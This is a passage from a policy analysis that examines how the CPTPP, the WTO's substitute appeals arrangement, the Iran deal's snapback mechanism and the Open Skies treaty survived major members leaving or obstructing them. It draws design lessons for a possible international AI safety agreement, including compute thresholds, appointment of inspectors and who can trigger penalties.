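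Once the agreement looked likely to go ahead, each country also had an economic reason not to be left out. MFAT's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership National Interest Analysis* (2018) estimated that joining would raise New Zealand's GDP by 0.3% to 1.0%. It estimated that GDP would fall by NZ$183 million if the others went ahead without New Zealand, because their exporters would undercut New Zealand's and investment would move to the members.

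These forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. The ministry cites other estimates of New Zealand's gain, ranging from 0.4% to 4.3% of GDP. A Tufts University study of the original TPP was the exception to the generally positive results. The ministry criticised it for assuming that economies would not adjust to changes in demand.

### Growth without the United States

The CPTPP has gained one member in almost eight years, the United Kingdom, which joined in December 2024. Canada was the last member to ratify the United Kingdom's entry, and the agreement has applied between the United Kingdom and all eleven original members since 1 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *UK secures full access to £13 trillion CPTPP trading bloc* (2026). The British government expects a long-run gain of about £2 billion a year from membership. The United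 Kingdom's entry raised the group's combined GDP from £9.8 trillion to £12.9 trillion on 2025 figures. The members now account for about 15% of the world economy, compared with about 38% for the twelve original TPP countries.

Costa Rica, which was due to join next, finished negotiating in May 2026, but in November its government told the members that it would not sign, as reported in La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión...* (2026). Two weeks later the members agreed to open accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026) adds that they will set up a temporary support office in Japan and a platform for cooperating against economic coercion.

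China applied to join in 2021, but the members have not opened talks with it. They decide such matters by consensus, so any one of them can block them. Schott expects growing pressure to relax the agreement's standards so that China can join, and thinks the American absence makes that more likely. An agreement that survives the loss of its largest member may thus come to depend on a new largest member with different aims.

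### Why an AI agreement would be harder to rescue

The eleven could save the TPP partly because they could keep its benefits for themselves. A footnote to the CPTPP says that "nothing in this Agreement shall provide any rights to any non-Party". Members can charge a lower tariff on each other's goods and the full tariff on everyone else's. Some reforms in the full TPP would have helped all foreign companies. As a result, in Petri's model, countries outside the original twelve would have gained $27 billion from the full TPP but would lose $8 billion from the smaller version.

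Countries that sign an AI safety agreement cannot reserve its protection for members in this way. If a group of countries agreed not to train a certain kind of system and the United States stayed out, Americans would still be safer because of the others' restraint. The members would remain exposed to whatever American companies built, and might also fall behind commercially. A country could therefore benefit from staying outside an AI safety agreement, even though it would lose by staying outside a trade agreement.

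The benefits of trade also add up pair by pair. A tariff cut between Japan and New Zealand is worth having whether or not the United States takes part, which is why countries with 35% of the group's GDP could keep almost half of their expected gains. The risk from AI, by contrast, may depend mostly on the least careful of the leading developers, in which case an agreement covering 28% of the world's computing power might prevent much less than 28% of the danger.

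Members could still reserve some benefits for themselves, such as shared computing facilities, safety-testing methods or the right to sell approved models in each other's markets. These might give smaller countries a reason to stay, much as access to Japan's market did for New Zealand. But they might not bring back the largest member. The United States gave up a predicted $131 billion by leaving the TPP, and its companies now face higher tariffs than Chinese ones in several CPTPP countries, yet it has stayed out. An AI agreement held together by such benefits could also keep its members but do little about the most dangerous systems.

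### A threshold based on computing power

Negotiators of an AI treaty might want to adopt the TPP's rule, with computing power in place of GDP, because restraint by a few small countries would achieve little. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, so all other countries together could reach only 28%. On that estimate, any threshold above 28% would let the United States stop the treaty from taking effect for any country, whether the threshold was the 55% used in the Paris Agreement or the TPP's 85%.

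A threshold of 28% or less would remove the United States' veto, but the United States could then meet it alone, so the test would not require any other country to join. China, with about 10%, could block the treaty only if the threshold were above 90%. To guarantee that both countries took part, negotiators would therefore have to give both a veto.

Counting how many countries have ratified, as the CPTPP does, would avoid this problem. The treaty could then take effect without the United States, but its members might have to limit their own AI development while the country with most of the hardware did not. Japan's threshold was probably meant to prevent the same kind of one-sided commitment in trade.

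## Trade appeals at the WTO after the United States blocked the Appellate Body

The United States withdrew from the TPP but is still a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for most international trade and judges disputes about them. It has used its membership to block all appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's equivalent of an appeals court, which has heard no appeals since 2019. Some members have since set up a substitute.

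### How a ruling becomes binding

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) requires a government that thinks another has broken the rules to ask for talks first. If these fail within 60 days, it can request a panel, normally of three independent experts, to judge the complaint. Either side may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and assigns three people to each case. A government that loses gets a reasonable period to comply, usually no more than 15 months. If it still does not comply or agree on compensation, the winner may retaliate, for example by raising tariffs, up to the value of the harm.

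All the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, formally decide each step. They decide most steps by reverse consensus, which means they create a panel, adopt a ruling or authorise retaliation unless everyone present agrees not to. A losing government cannot block a ruling by objecting, because the winner would also have to agree to reject it. A defendant can delay a panel only once. The United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), so Brazil will get its panel if it asks again.

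Members of the Appellate Body serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. Under WTO rules, vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", but there is no special procedure for filling them. Ordinary consensus therefore applies, and an appointment fails if any WTO member present formally objects. This allows a single government to keep every seat empty, even though it cannot block a ruling by itself.

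The United States blocked the Appellate Body by refusing to approve replacements as people's terms ended. In December 2019 the body fell below the three people it needs to hear a case, and the last remaining person's term ended in 2020. At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 WTO members that the process of filling the seats begin. It was the 102nd time the group had made the proposal, and the United States again refused.

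### What the United States objected to

The United States mainly complains that the Appellate Body made law. The dispute rules forbid rulings that add to or diminish what governments agreed in the treaties, and the United States has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in which it believes this happened. Many of its grievances concern anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods sold abroad for less than at home. Under the WTO's anti-dumping agreement, panels must accept a government's reading of the text if it is one of several permissible readings. The Appellate Body nonetheless ruled repeatedly against "zeroing", an American way of calculating these duties that raises them by giving no credit for sales above the home price.

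A second complaint, that appeals took too long, is correct. The rules allow at most 90 days for an appeal. The last 20 appeals took 360 days on average, and the Appellate Body last met the limit in July 2014, according to Pauwelyn (2023) in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*. Part of the cause was higher demand, since governments appealed 88% of panel reports in 2016, compared with an average of 68% over the previous ten years. Empty seats on the Appellate Body probably added to the delays in its final years.

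The United States also had few ways to push back against appeal rulings other than refusing appointments to the Appellate Body. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) relays the criticism that nothing checks the adoption of these rulings, because stopping one requires a consensus that includes the winner. Three-quarters of the members can in principle issue an official interpretation that corrects the judges, but they have not used that power. The United States could refuse appointments alone, but doing so also took away appeals in disputes that had nothing to do with it.

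Colombia's group replies that members are still obliged to fill vacancies while they discuss reform. The United States will not accept a fully working Appellate Body during those discussions. In April 2026, Third World Network reported that the United States doubted whether even a reformed dispute system would be viable. The blockade might therefore continue even if members fix the faults that the United States has named.

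### Appeals into the void

Article 16.4 of the dispute rules bars WTO members from considering a panel's ruling for adoption until any appeal is complete. Because nobody sits on the Appellate Body, an appeal is never completed, so the ruling never binds and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The United States made the first such appeal in December 2019, in a dispute with India, according to Clifford Chance's *The WTO's Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (2020).

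On 30 January 2026, a panel ruled against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate and energy law, that reward companies for using domestic content (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). China had brought the case. The United States again appealed to the non-functioning Appellate Body, at the same February meeting where it blocked, for the 95th time, the proposal to fill the body's seats (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

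Other governments also appeal into the void. By April 2025, losing parties had appealed 32 panel rulings this way, according to a WTO count cited in Wikipedia's article *Appellate Body*. The United States had brought two of those disputes and was the defendant in eleven, so the other 19 were between other members. Kanth describes two more appealed rulings, one on the American tax credits and one from October 2025 on European duties on Indonesian steel, which brings the total to at least 34. The European Union and Indonesia both appealed the steel ruling, although the EU is the main sponsor of the substitute court. The EU said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to use that court for this dispute.

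Losing governments don't always take this route. In *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, Pahis (2024) catalogued the disputes of 2020 to 2022 and found that some losers went to arbitration and others did not appeal at all. Governments also keep bringing cases, with 13 started in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). A panel's ruling can still be useful in negotiations, even if the loser can stop it from becoming binding.

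### A substitute appeals court

The EU circulated a draft of its substitute in May 2019, seven months before the Appellate Body stopped working. Nineteen participants, counting the EU as one, announced the final version in April 2020 in the WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020), or MPIA. It is a fallback arrangement like the CPTPP, but it needed no new treaty because Article 25 of the existing dispute rules already let any two members settle a dispute by arbitration if both agreed. The parties must accept the award, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it. The wider membership does not have to adopt the award, so the United States cannot block it.

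Participants promise not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear appeals. That promise is only political, so the two sides in each dispute also sign a binding arbitration agreement within 60 days of the panel's creation. Before the panel circulates its final report to all WTO members, a party that wants to appeal asks it to suspend its work. The party then has 20 days to file the appeal. Suspending the work before circulation avoids triggering Article 16.4, under which circulation would start the ordinary process of adoption or appeal.

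Three arbitrators, drawn by rotation from a standing pool of ten, hear the case. They have 90 days to issue an award unless the parties agree to extend, and they can limit the length of submissions and hearings to meet the deadline.

A participant can leave the MPIA by notifying the other WTO members, but any arbitration agreement it has already signed stays in force. This acts as a survival clause, because a government that has signed cannot escape a case it expects to lose by leaving halfway through. Pauwelyn, who belonged to the original pool of arbitrators, reports that the parties had signed these agreements on time in all eight disputes between participants that had a panel by 2023.

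Membership has grown steadily. A ministerial statement, the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), listed 34 participants in March 2026, including China, Japan and the United Kingdom, and Cambodia joined in September. The arrangement now covers 62 WTO members, counting each EU country separately, and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea have not joined.

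The 60.4% figure overstates the protection, because the arrangement covers a dispute only if both sides take part. If participants traded with outsiders as readily as with each other, only about 36% of world trade (0.604 × 0.604) would run between two participants. The true share is probably higher, since neighbours trade more and all the EU's members take part. But the arrangement doesn't cover Brazil's complaint against American tariffs, because Brazil belongs to it and the United States does not. If Brazil wins before a panel, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can't hear the case.

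### What the arbitrators have decided

Before the MPIA produced an award, Turkey, which is not a participant, agreed to a one-off arbitration under Article 25 in a dispute over its treatment of imported medicines. Wolters Kluwer's *Three Years of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* notes that the parties borrowed several of the MPIA's procedures. A non-participant can therefore use the method for a single case, but only if it chooses to.

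The first award under the MPIA itself concerned frozen fries. Colombia had put anti-dumping duties on fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and the EU complained in November 2019. A panel found several violations, and Colombia appealed. In December 2022, 74 days after the appeal began, the arbitrators reversed one of the panel's findings and upheld three. Colombia disagreed with parts of the award but told the other members it would comply.

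The arbitrators also gave governments more latitude on anti-dumping duties, something the United States had wanted. They asked whether a competent interpreter could have reached Colombia's reading of the text, even if they would have read it differently. *No Small Fry*, a law article on the case, argues that their reasoning contradicts itself and does not solve the American problem. The decision did not persuade the United States to join.

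In September 2025, *Some MPIA Updates* (IELP Blog, 2025) reported that a panel was still examining whether Colombia had complied with the binding award in the dispute over fries. The process is slow, but if Colombia had been able to appeal to the blocked Appellate Body, there would have been no binding award to comply with.

The second award went against China, a much larger economy. It concerned patents that any company must use to follow a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones. In August 2020 China's highest court held that Chinese courts could forbid the owners of such patents to enforce them abroad, and fine those who disobeyed 1 million yuan a day, according to China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU's Loss Regarding China's Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025). The EU argued that these orders, known as anti-suit injunctions, broke the WTO's agreement on intellectual property.

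The panel agreed in 2025 that China had such a policy but rejected most of the EU's case against it. On 21 July 2025 the arbitrators reversed key parts of that ruling and found the policy unlawful, according to JD Supra's *EU v China*. They recommended that China change it. The panel had taken more than two years, although the dispute rules allow nine months, so the whole process is still slow even with a faster appeal.

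South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) criticises the award for creating cross-border obligations that the treaty does not contain. The United States made a very similar complaint about the Appellate Body, which led it to block that body. A substitute court can provoke the same complaint even if it delivers rulings on time.

The arrangement has produced only two awards, but it may also affect disputes that never reach an appeal. Pauwelyn suggests that it helped Australia and Canada to settle a dispute over wine, and Costa Rica to accept a ruling on avocados in Mexico's favour. Those governments might have done the same without it. The two awards are better evidence, because in both cases the arrangement prevented a losing government from stalling the ruling by appealing to the blocked Appellate Body.

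### Appointing AI inspectors and evaluators

Suppose an AI agreement created a seven-person board to inspect data centres and evaluate frontier models. If the agreement's members appointed the board by consensus, the largest member could remain in the agreement, reject every candidate and wait for the current appointees' terms to end.

The WTO's rule for choosing panellists prevents one member from blocking appointments. If the two sides cannot agree on a panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose the panellists. An AI agreement could likewise give its members 60 days to fill a vacancy by consensus, after which the head of its secretariat would appoint someone from a list that independent experts had already screened. The largest member might then try to keep the head's post empty, so a deputy should take over automatically and have the same power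 to appoint.

Evaluators should also stay in office until their successors arrive. MPIA participants still choose the pool of arbitrators by consensus, so any of them could block a new arbitrator. But the MPIA's text sets no date on which an arbitrator's service ends, so a deadlock would leave the old pool in place. Participants formed the first pool in July 2020 and planned to start renewing it after two years. An updated pool did not take effect until June 2025, but arbitrators were available for the fries case in the meantime.

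The agreement also needs a rule for when the posts are empty anyway. At the WTO, one more sentence in Article 16.4, making a panel's ruling final if nobody could hear the appeal within 90 days, would have stopped members from blocking rulings by appealing to an empty Appellate Body. At a session in October 2026, members discussed making panel reports final. Under an AI agreement, an inspector's finding that a developer had broken a training limit could take effect unless a working review board overturned it by a deadline. A member that emptied the board would then lose its chance to appeal.

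Such rules would make the evaluators hard to remove, which could worry governments that expected them to exceed their powers. Members could therefore allow a two-thirds majority to overrule the evaluators' reading of the agreement. An unhappy government would then have another option before blocking appointments or leaving, but if the threshold were too low, a powerful member could gather enough votes to overturn any finding it disliked. Appointment rules also cannot make a government open its data centres. If the largest member refused to admit inspectors, even a full board could only report the refusal.

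## The Iran nuclear deal and its automatic return of sanctions

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal faced a blocking problem much like the one at the WTO, because Russia or China could veto new United Nations sanctions if Iran broke its promises. They therefore agreed on snapback, under which lifted sanctions return automatically unless the UN Security Council votes to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025, seven years after the United States left the deal. By then Iran had far exceeded the deal's main limits, and inspectors had lost track of much of its nuclear programme.

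### The bargain of 2015

Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In return, the others promised relief from sanctions.

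The deal's main limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons need about 90%. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium up to 3.67% and to keep at most 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. Iran also agreed not to enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for fifteen years.

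The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). *Resolution 2231* (2015) provided that earlier sanctions would end once the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps, which it did in January 2016. The resolution, including the automatic return of sanctions known as snapback, was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

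The United States was the largest member because of its economic power. Iran wanted to sell oil and use foreign banks, and the United States could bar any foreign company that dealt with Iran from the American market. European promises of sanctions relief were therefore worth much less to Iran without American relief.

### How snapback reverses a veto

Any "JCPOA participant State" can start snapback by notifying the Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must submit one. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The complaining state can stop the process by reporting that the parties have resolved the issue.

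A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. Normally this protects a country with an ally among the permanent members, since Russia could veto new sanctions on Iran even if the other fourteen members wanted them. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief. A Russian veto would only help bring the sanctions back, and a British, French or American veto would restore them even if every other member objected. The WTO's reverse consensus works similarly.

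Snapback was also hard to use twice. Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, and the resolution notes this warning. In *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, which sets out Russia's legal position, Polyanskiy (2025) points out that the resolution contains no procedure for lifting the restored sanctions. To lift them, the Council would need to pass an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

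### How long Iran kept to the limits

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would reimpose its sanctions. The deal had no notice period. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, the US ambassador to the UN, Craft (2020), described the deal as a set of non-binding political commitments that any participant could lawfully stop performing at any time. Russia argues that the deal became binding when the UN Security Council endorsed it and attached it to the resolution.

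Iran kept to the main limits for more than a year after the American exit. In May 2019 it announced that it would stop meeting some of its commitments. The three European governments' 2025 notification to the Council, transmitted in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025), dates the IAEA's reports of Iranian non-performance from July 2019, fourteen months after the exit. Polyanskiy, who disagrees with the three governments about almost everything else, also writes that Iran complied for over a year.

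Iran's early breaches were modest. In November 2019 the IAEA reported a stockpile of 372.3 kg of uranium, enriched to at most 4.5%. In May 2025 it reported 8,413.3 kg, at least 28 times the limit. That included 408.6 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which the European governments said was more than nine times the amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

The American exit probably caused the first breaches, but it does not explain all of this growth. Iran kept to the limits while it hoped for economic relief, and began to exceed them soon after Washington moved to cut off its remaining oil sales. But Iran first enriched uranium to 60% in April 2021, while the Biden administration was negotiating a return to the deal, and the European governments say Iran rejected two proposed settlements in 2022.

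### What inspectors could still see

Inspections continued after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits. During 2019 and 2020, inspectors could still measure its uranium stockpile as it grew, so other governments knew fairly precisely how far Iran had gone beyond the limits.

In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, a set of stricter inspection rules that helps the IAEA look for undeclared activity. Inspectors kept visiting declared nuclear sites because a separate treaty still required Iran to give them access. Cameras kept recording in places such as centrifuge workshops, but Iran withheld the footage. It removed 27 cameras in June 2022 and barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors in September 2023.

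Beutin and colleagues report that even before the 2025 war, the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, meaning an unbroken record of what exists and where it has gone. If that record has a gap, returning inspectors can count the centrifuges they find but cannot easily tell whether Iran moved others elsewhere in the meantime.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors in Iran visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 board meeting.

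The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched up to 60% is 440.9 kg. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), so inspectors have now missed about seventeen checks. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about shortly before the strikes. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. The war caused most of the recent loss of access, but the gap in the centrifuge records began four years earlier.

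### Why INSTEX handled so little trade

France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried to keep some economic benefits flowing to Iran after the United States left the deal. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a company in Paris that was meant to let European and Iranian firms trade without sending money between Europe and Iran.

Suppose a German firm sold medicine to an Iranian hospital while a French firm bought Iranian pistachios. The French buyer would pay the German seller, and a partner company in Iran would arrange for the hospital to pay the pistachio exporter. Both sellers would get their money, and no bank would have to make a payment between Europe and Iran.

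INSTEX completed one transaction, a March 2020 export of medical goods worth about €500,000, and its owners closed it in 2023. Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

INSTEX could arrange payments, but it couldn't protect its users from American penalties. Any firm with a large business in the United States had far more to lose there than it could earn in Iran. The EU forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions, but the French oil company Total still gave up a major Iranian gas project in 2018. INSTEX began with food, medicine and medical devices, which the American sanctions already largely exempted, so even heavy use of it would have replaced little of the lost trade.

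The method also needed trade in both directions. Iran's exports to Europe had been mainly oil, which European refiners had stopped buying, so INSTEX had few payments owed to Iranian exporters to match against Iran's purchases.

The European governments blamed Iran for obstructing INSTEX, while Polyanskiy blames the Europeans for complying with American sanctions more than they had to. Both complaints may be partly true, but even if Iran had been more cooperative, it would still have had to find European companies willing to risk their American business.

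### The American attempt of 2020

An arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October 2020. After the Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend it, the United States invoked snapback on 20 August, more than two years after leaving the deal.

Craft based the American case on the wording of Resolution 2231. Paragraph 10 names both the United States and the EU as "JCPOA participants". The next paragraph gives the right of complaint to any "JCPOA participant State", and the word "State" excludes the EU. Craft argued that the drafters therefore knew how to restrict the right and could have limited it to states that were still taking part, and that one country's change of policy could not alter the Council's text.

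Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected the attempt. They mainly objected that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal because it had stopped participating. Trump's own order of May 2018 was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation" in the deal. Opponents also argued that a state cannot claim rights under an arrangement after rejecting its duties. Craft replied that the American exit had broken no legal duty, since the deal was not binding.

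The American argument from the literal text was stronger than it would appear from the vote count, because a list of names does not normally change when one of the listed parties changes its policy. But the American reading would have let a state that had abandoned the deal punish Iran for violating it.

No court decided which reading was right. The Council's president declined to put forward the draft that would have led to a vote. In September the United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but the UN did not restore them and almost no other government treated them as in force. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. Snapback was supposed to need no new political decision, but it still depended on other governments and UN officials accepting the complaint as valid.

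### The European use of 2025

Britain, France and Germany invoked snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. On 19 September the Council rejected a draft to continue the relief, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (CGTN, *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later, a Chinese and Russian draft to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

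Both drafts fell five votes short of the required nine, so nobody needed a veto to defeat them. Snapback still decided the outcome, because if the nine members that opposed the drafts had instead proposed new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal.

Russia had three main objections to the European complaint. The first was that the Europeans had not completed the deal's own process for disputes, which began in a joint commission of the participants and could go on to their foreign ministers and a three-member advisory board. Polyanskiy argues that they had to do so before going to the Council, and that the participants had never agreed to start the process. The second was that the Europeans were in breach themselves, because they had kept sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023. The third was that Iran's breaches were a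 lawful response to the American exit.

The three European countries, known as the E3, replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025). They said they had started the dispute process in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had publicly acknowledged this the same day. They also said they had followed every step in Resolution 2231 and that Iran had turned down an offer to postpone snapback.

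The text of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans on procedure. It only "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute process, but its paragraphs on the complaint and the 30-day clock use "decides", the Council's word for binding measures. Russia's second objection is harder to dismiss, because European governments had relied on a similar idea in 2020, when they argued that a state could not reject the deal and keep its rights. They can answer that they never left the deal, and that they kept the disputed sanctions in 2023 only after Iran had been in breach for four years. On this view, a state must still belong to the deal to invoke snapback, but need not have complied with it perfectly.

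### Sanctions without monitors

More than a year later, the permanent members still disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. Britain, France, the United States and the UN's permanent staff treat them as restored. Russia and China maintain that nobody validly invoked snapback and that the Council finished with the Iranian nuclear issue in October 2025. In June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether it could meet to discuss the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Eleven of the fifteen members voted to hold the meeting.

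Snapback also restored the mandate for a panel of experts to investigate sanctions violations. The UN Secretary-General proposed members, but the panel never began work because the Council has to approve them by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Russia and China could therefore keep the panel empty, much as the United States has done with the WTO's Appellate Body.

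On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, which ended the mandate. Snapback had prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it did not protect the panel meant to monitor them. Two weeks later the British ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bind every UN member, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026).

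Western governments may now build a fallback outside the UN. France's ambassador said after the veto that France would study how to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team that includes the United States and the three European countries, like the one that replaced a UN panel on North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024 (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal*, 2026). The United States is seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Such a team could publish evidence of violations but couldn't make Russia or China act on it.

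Snapback outlasted the American exit because the Europeans could use it without American help. But it was much less useful for keeping Iran within the deal's limits. A threat to take back sanctions relief works best when the relief is valuable, and American sanctions had removed most of that value in 2018. Iran then had less to lose by breaking the deal, and the Europeans had no comparable benefit to offer.

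### Who should hold the trigger in an AI agreement

Suppose an AI agreement cut off advanced chips to any member that exceeded a cap on training compute, and any member could trigger the penalty by filing a complaint. If the United States left, it might still want to use that right against China while training models above the cap itself. Listing the states entitled to complain by name could lead to a repeat of the 2020 dispute. Drafters could avoid this by giving the right only to a state that is bound by the agreement on the day it complains.

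That wording would still let a departing member file a complaint during its notice period and leave the others to deal with the consequences. The right to complain should therefore end when a state gives notice. This would be a little harsh on a state that must still obey the cap for another year, but the state could give its evidence to a remaining member and ask it to complain.

The remaining members also need to decide how many of them it takes to start the penalty. If one is enough, a single government can misuse the penalty. Requiring three would make misuse harder, but the departed power could then protect a friendly state by pressuring a few small members. Alternatively, a finding by the agreement's inspectors could start the penalty without a complaint from any government. That would work only if no member could keep the inspectors' posts empty.

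Whoever can trigger a penalty must also be able to impose it. The Security Council had imposed the UN sanctions on Iran itself, so it could restore them after the United States left the deal. A ban on chip sales depends on American export controls. If the United States left an AI agreement, the remaining members would need to control something else the offender wanted, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, and agree in advance to withhold it.

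## Observation flights after the United States and Russia left Open Skies

The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies allows its members to photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia thirteen months later. The other 32 members have kept the treaty in force, although Russia was the country many of them most wanted to watch.

### How the flights work

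Each member must accept a yearly quota of flights. According to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, the quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 or fewer for everyone else. A member cannot declare any area off limits and may restrict a flight only for weather or safety.

The treaty permits still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar. The treaty's commission must certify any new technology, which must also be commercially available to all members, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This stops rich countries from using the flights to collect images that others could not.

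The country that makes a flight and the country it flies over both get the images, and any other member can buy copies (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Members can also join flights on each other's aircraft. A small country with no satellites or suitable planes could therefore see what France or the United States had photographed in Russia. Members had made about 1,500 flights by October 2019.

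### Why the United States left

The main American complaint was that Russia restricted flights over its territory. From 2014 it limited flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. It also refused flights within 10 km of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. The treaty bans flights that close to a non-member's border, and Russia regards both regions as independent states. Almost every other government regards them as part of Georgia, which is a member.

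The Trump administration also accused Russia of having "weaponized" the treaty by photographing critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). This is a weaker complaint about compliance, because the treaty lets observers photograph anything below their route.

Ten NATO members, along with Finland and Sweden, which were then outside the alliance, said they shared US concerns about Russia but regretted the US decision to leave and would keep implementing the treaty. Davis reports that no other member considered Russia's violations serious enough to endanger the treaty. The dispute over Kaliningrad had eased slightly in February 2020, when Russia allowed a 505 km flight there.

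The United States gave six months' notice in May 2020, so its exit took effect nineteen days after Joe Biden won the presidential election. Biden had condemned the decision as a candidate but declined to reverse it as president. Rejoining would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a legally doubtful way to avoid one, and the State Department told allies that rejoining would send the "wrong message" while Russia was still violating the treaty.

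### Russia's demand for guarantees

The treaty initially survived the American exit. In October 2020 the members agreed on flight quotas for 2021, and Russia replaced the flights it would have made over the United States with flights over Europe. Russia had already been more interested in observing Europe, according to Daily Sabah (2020).

The American exit left Russia at a disadvantage. Russian planes could no longer fly over the United States, while American allies could still photograph Russia and might give Washington the pictures. In November Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, asked the remaining members for legally binding promises not to give the United States data from flights over Russia and to allow Russian flights over American bases on their territory.

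According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, after the United States left, Russia put a draft decision to the treaty's commission on 11 December 2020, and the members were due to discuss it further in January. On 22 December, Russia instead said it would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the draft before 1 January. Sixteen European members refused on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the commission. Two weeks later, Russia announced that it would start leaving. It gave formal notice in June 2021 and left on 18 December.

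The sixteen probably had several reasons to refuse. Russia had given them about ten days, over Christmas, to accept a binding change that the commission had not finished discussing. Most of them were in NATO and relied on American intelligence about Russia, so promising to withhold their own intelligence from the United States would have been awkward. An ally might also have asked them to break the promise in a crisis. Russia could not have checked whether they kept it, so making it might not have settled the matter for long.

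It is unclear how much Russia cared about the images. American satellites could already photograph Russian bases in detail, so a few more pictures from allied planes would have added little to what Washington knew. While Russia was asking for guarantees, it stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules that made foreign ones nearly impossible. But Russian officials said for months that they might reconsider if the United States came back, and Putin signed the withdrawal law only after Biden had declined to rejoin. Russia may have objected more to the United States getting the images without accepting flights itself than to what it would learn from them.

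### What the remaining members can still observe

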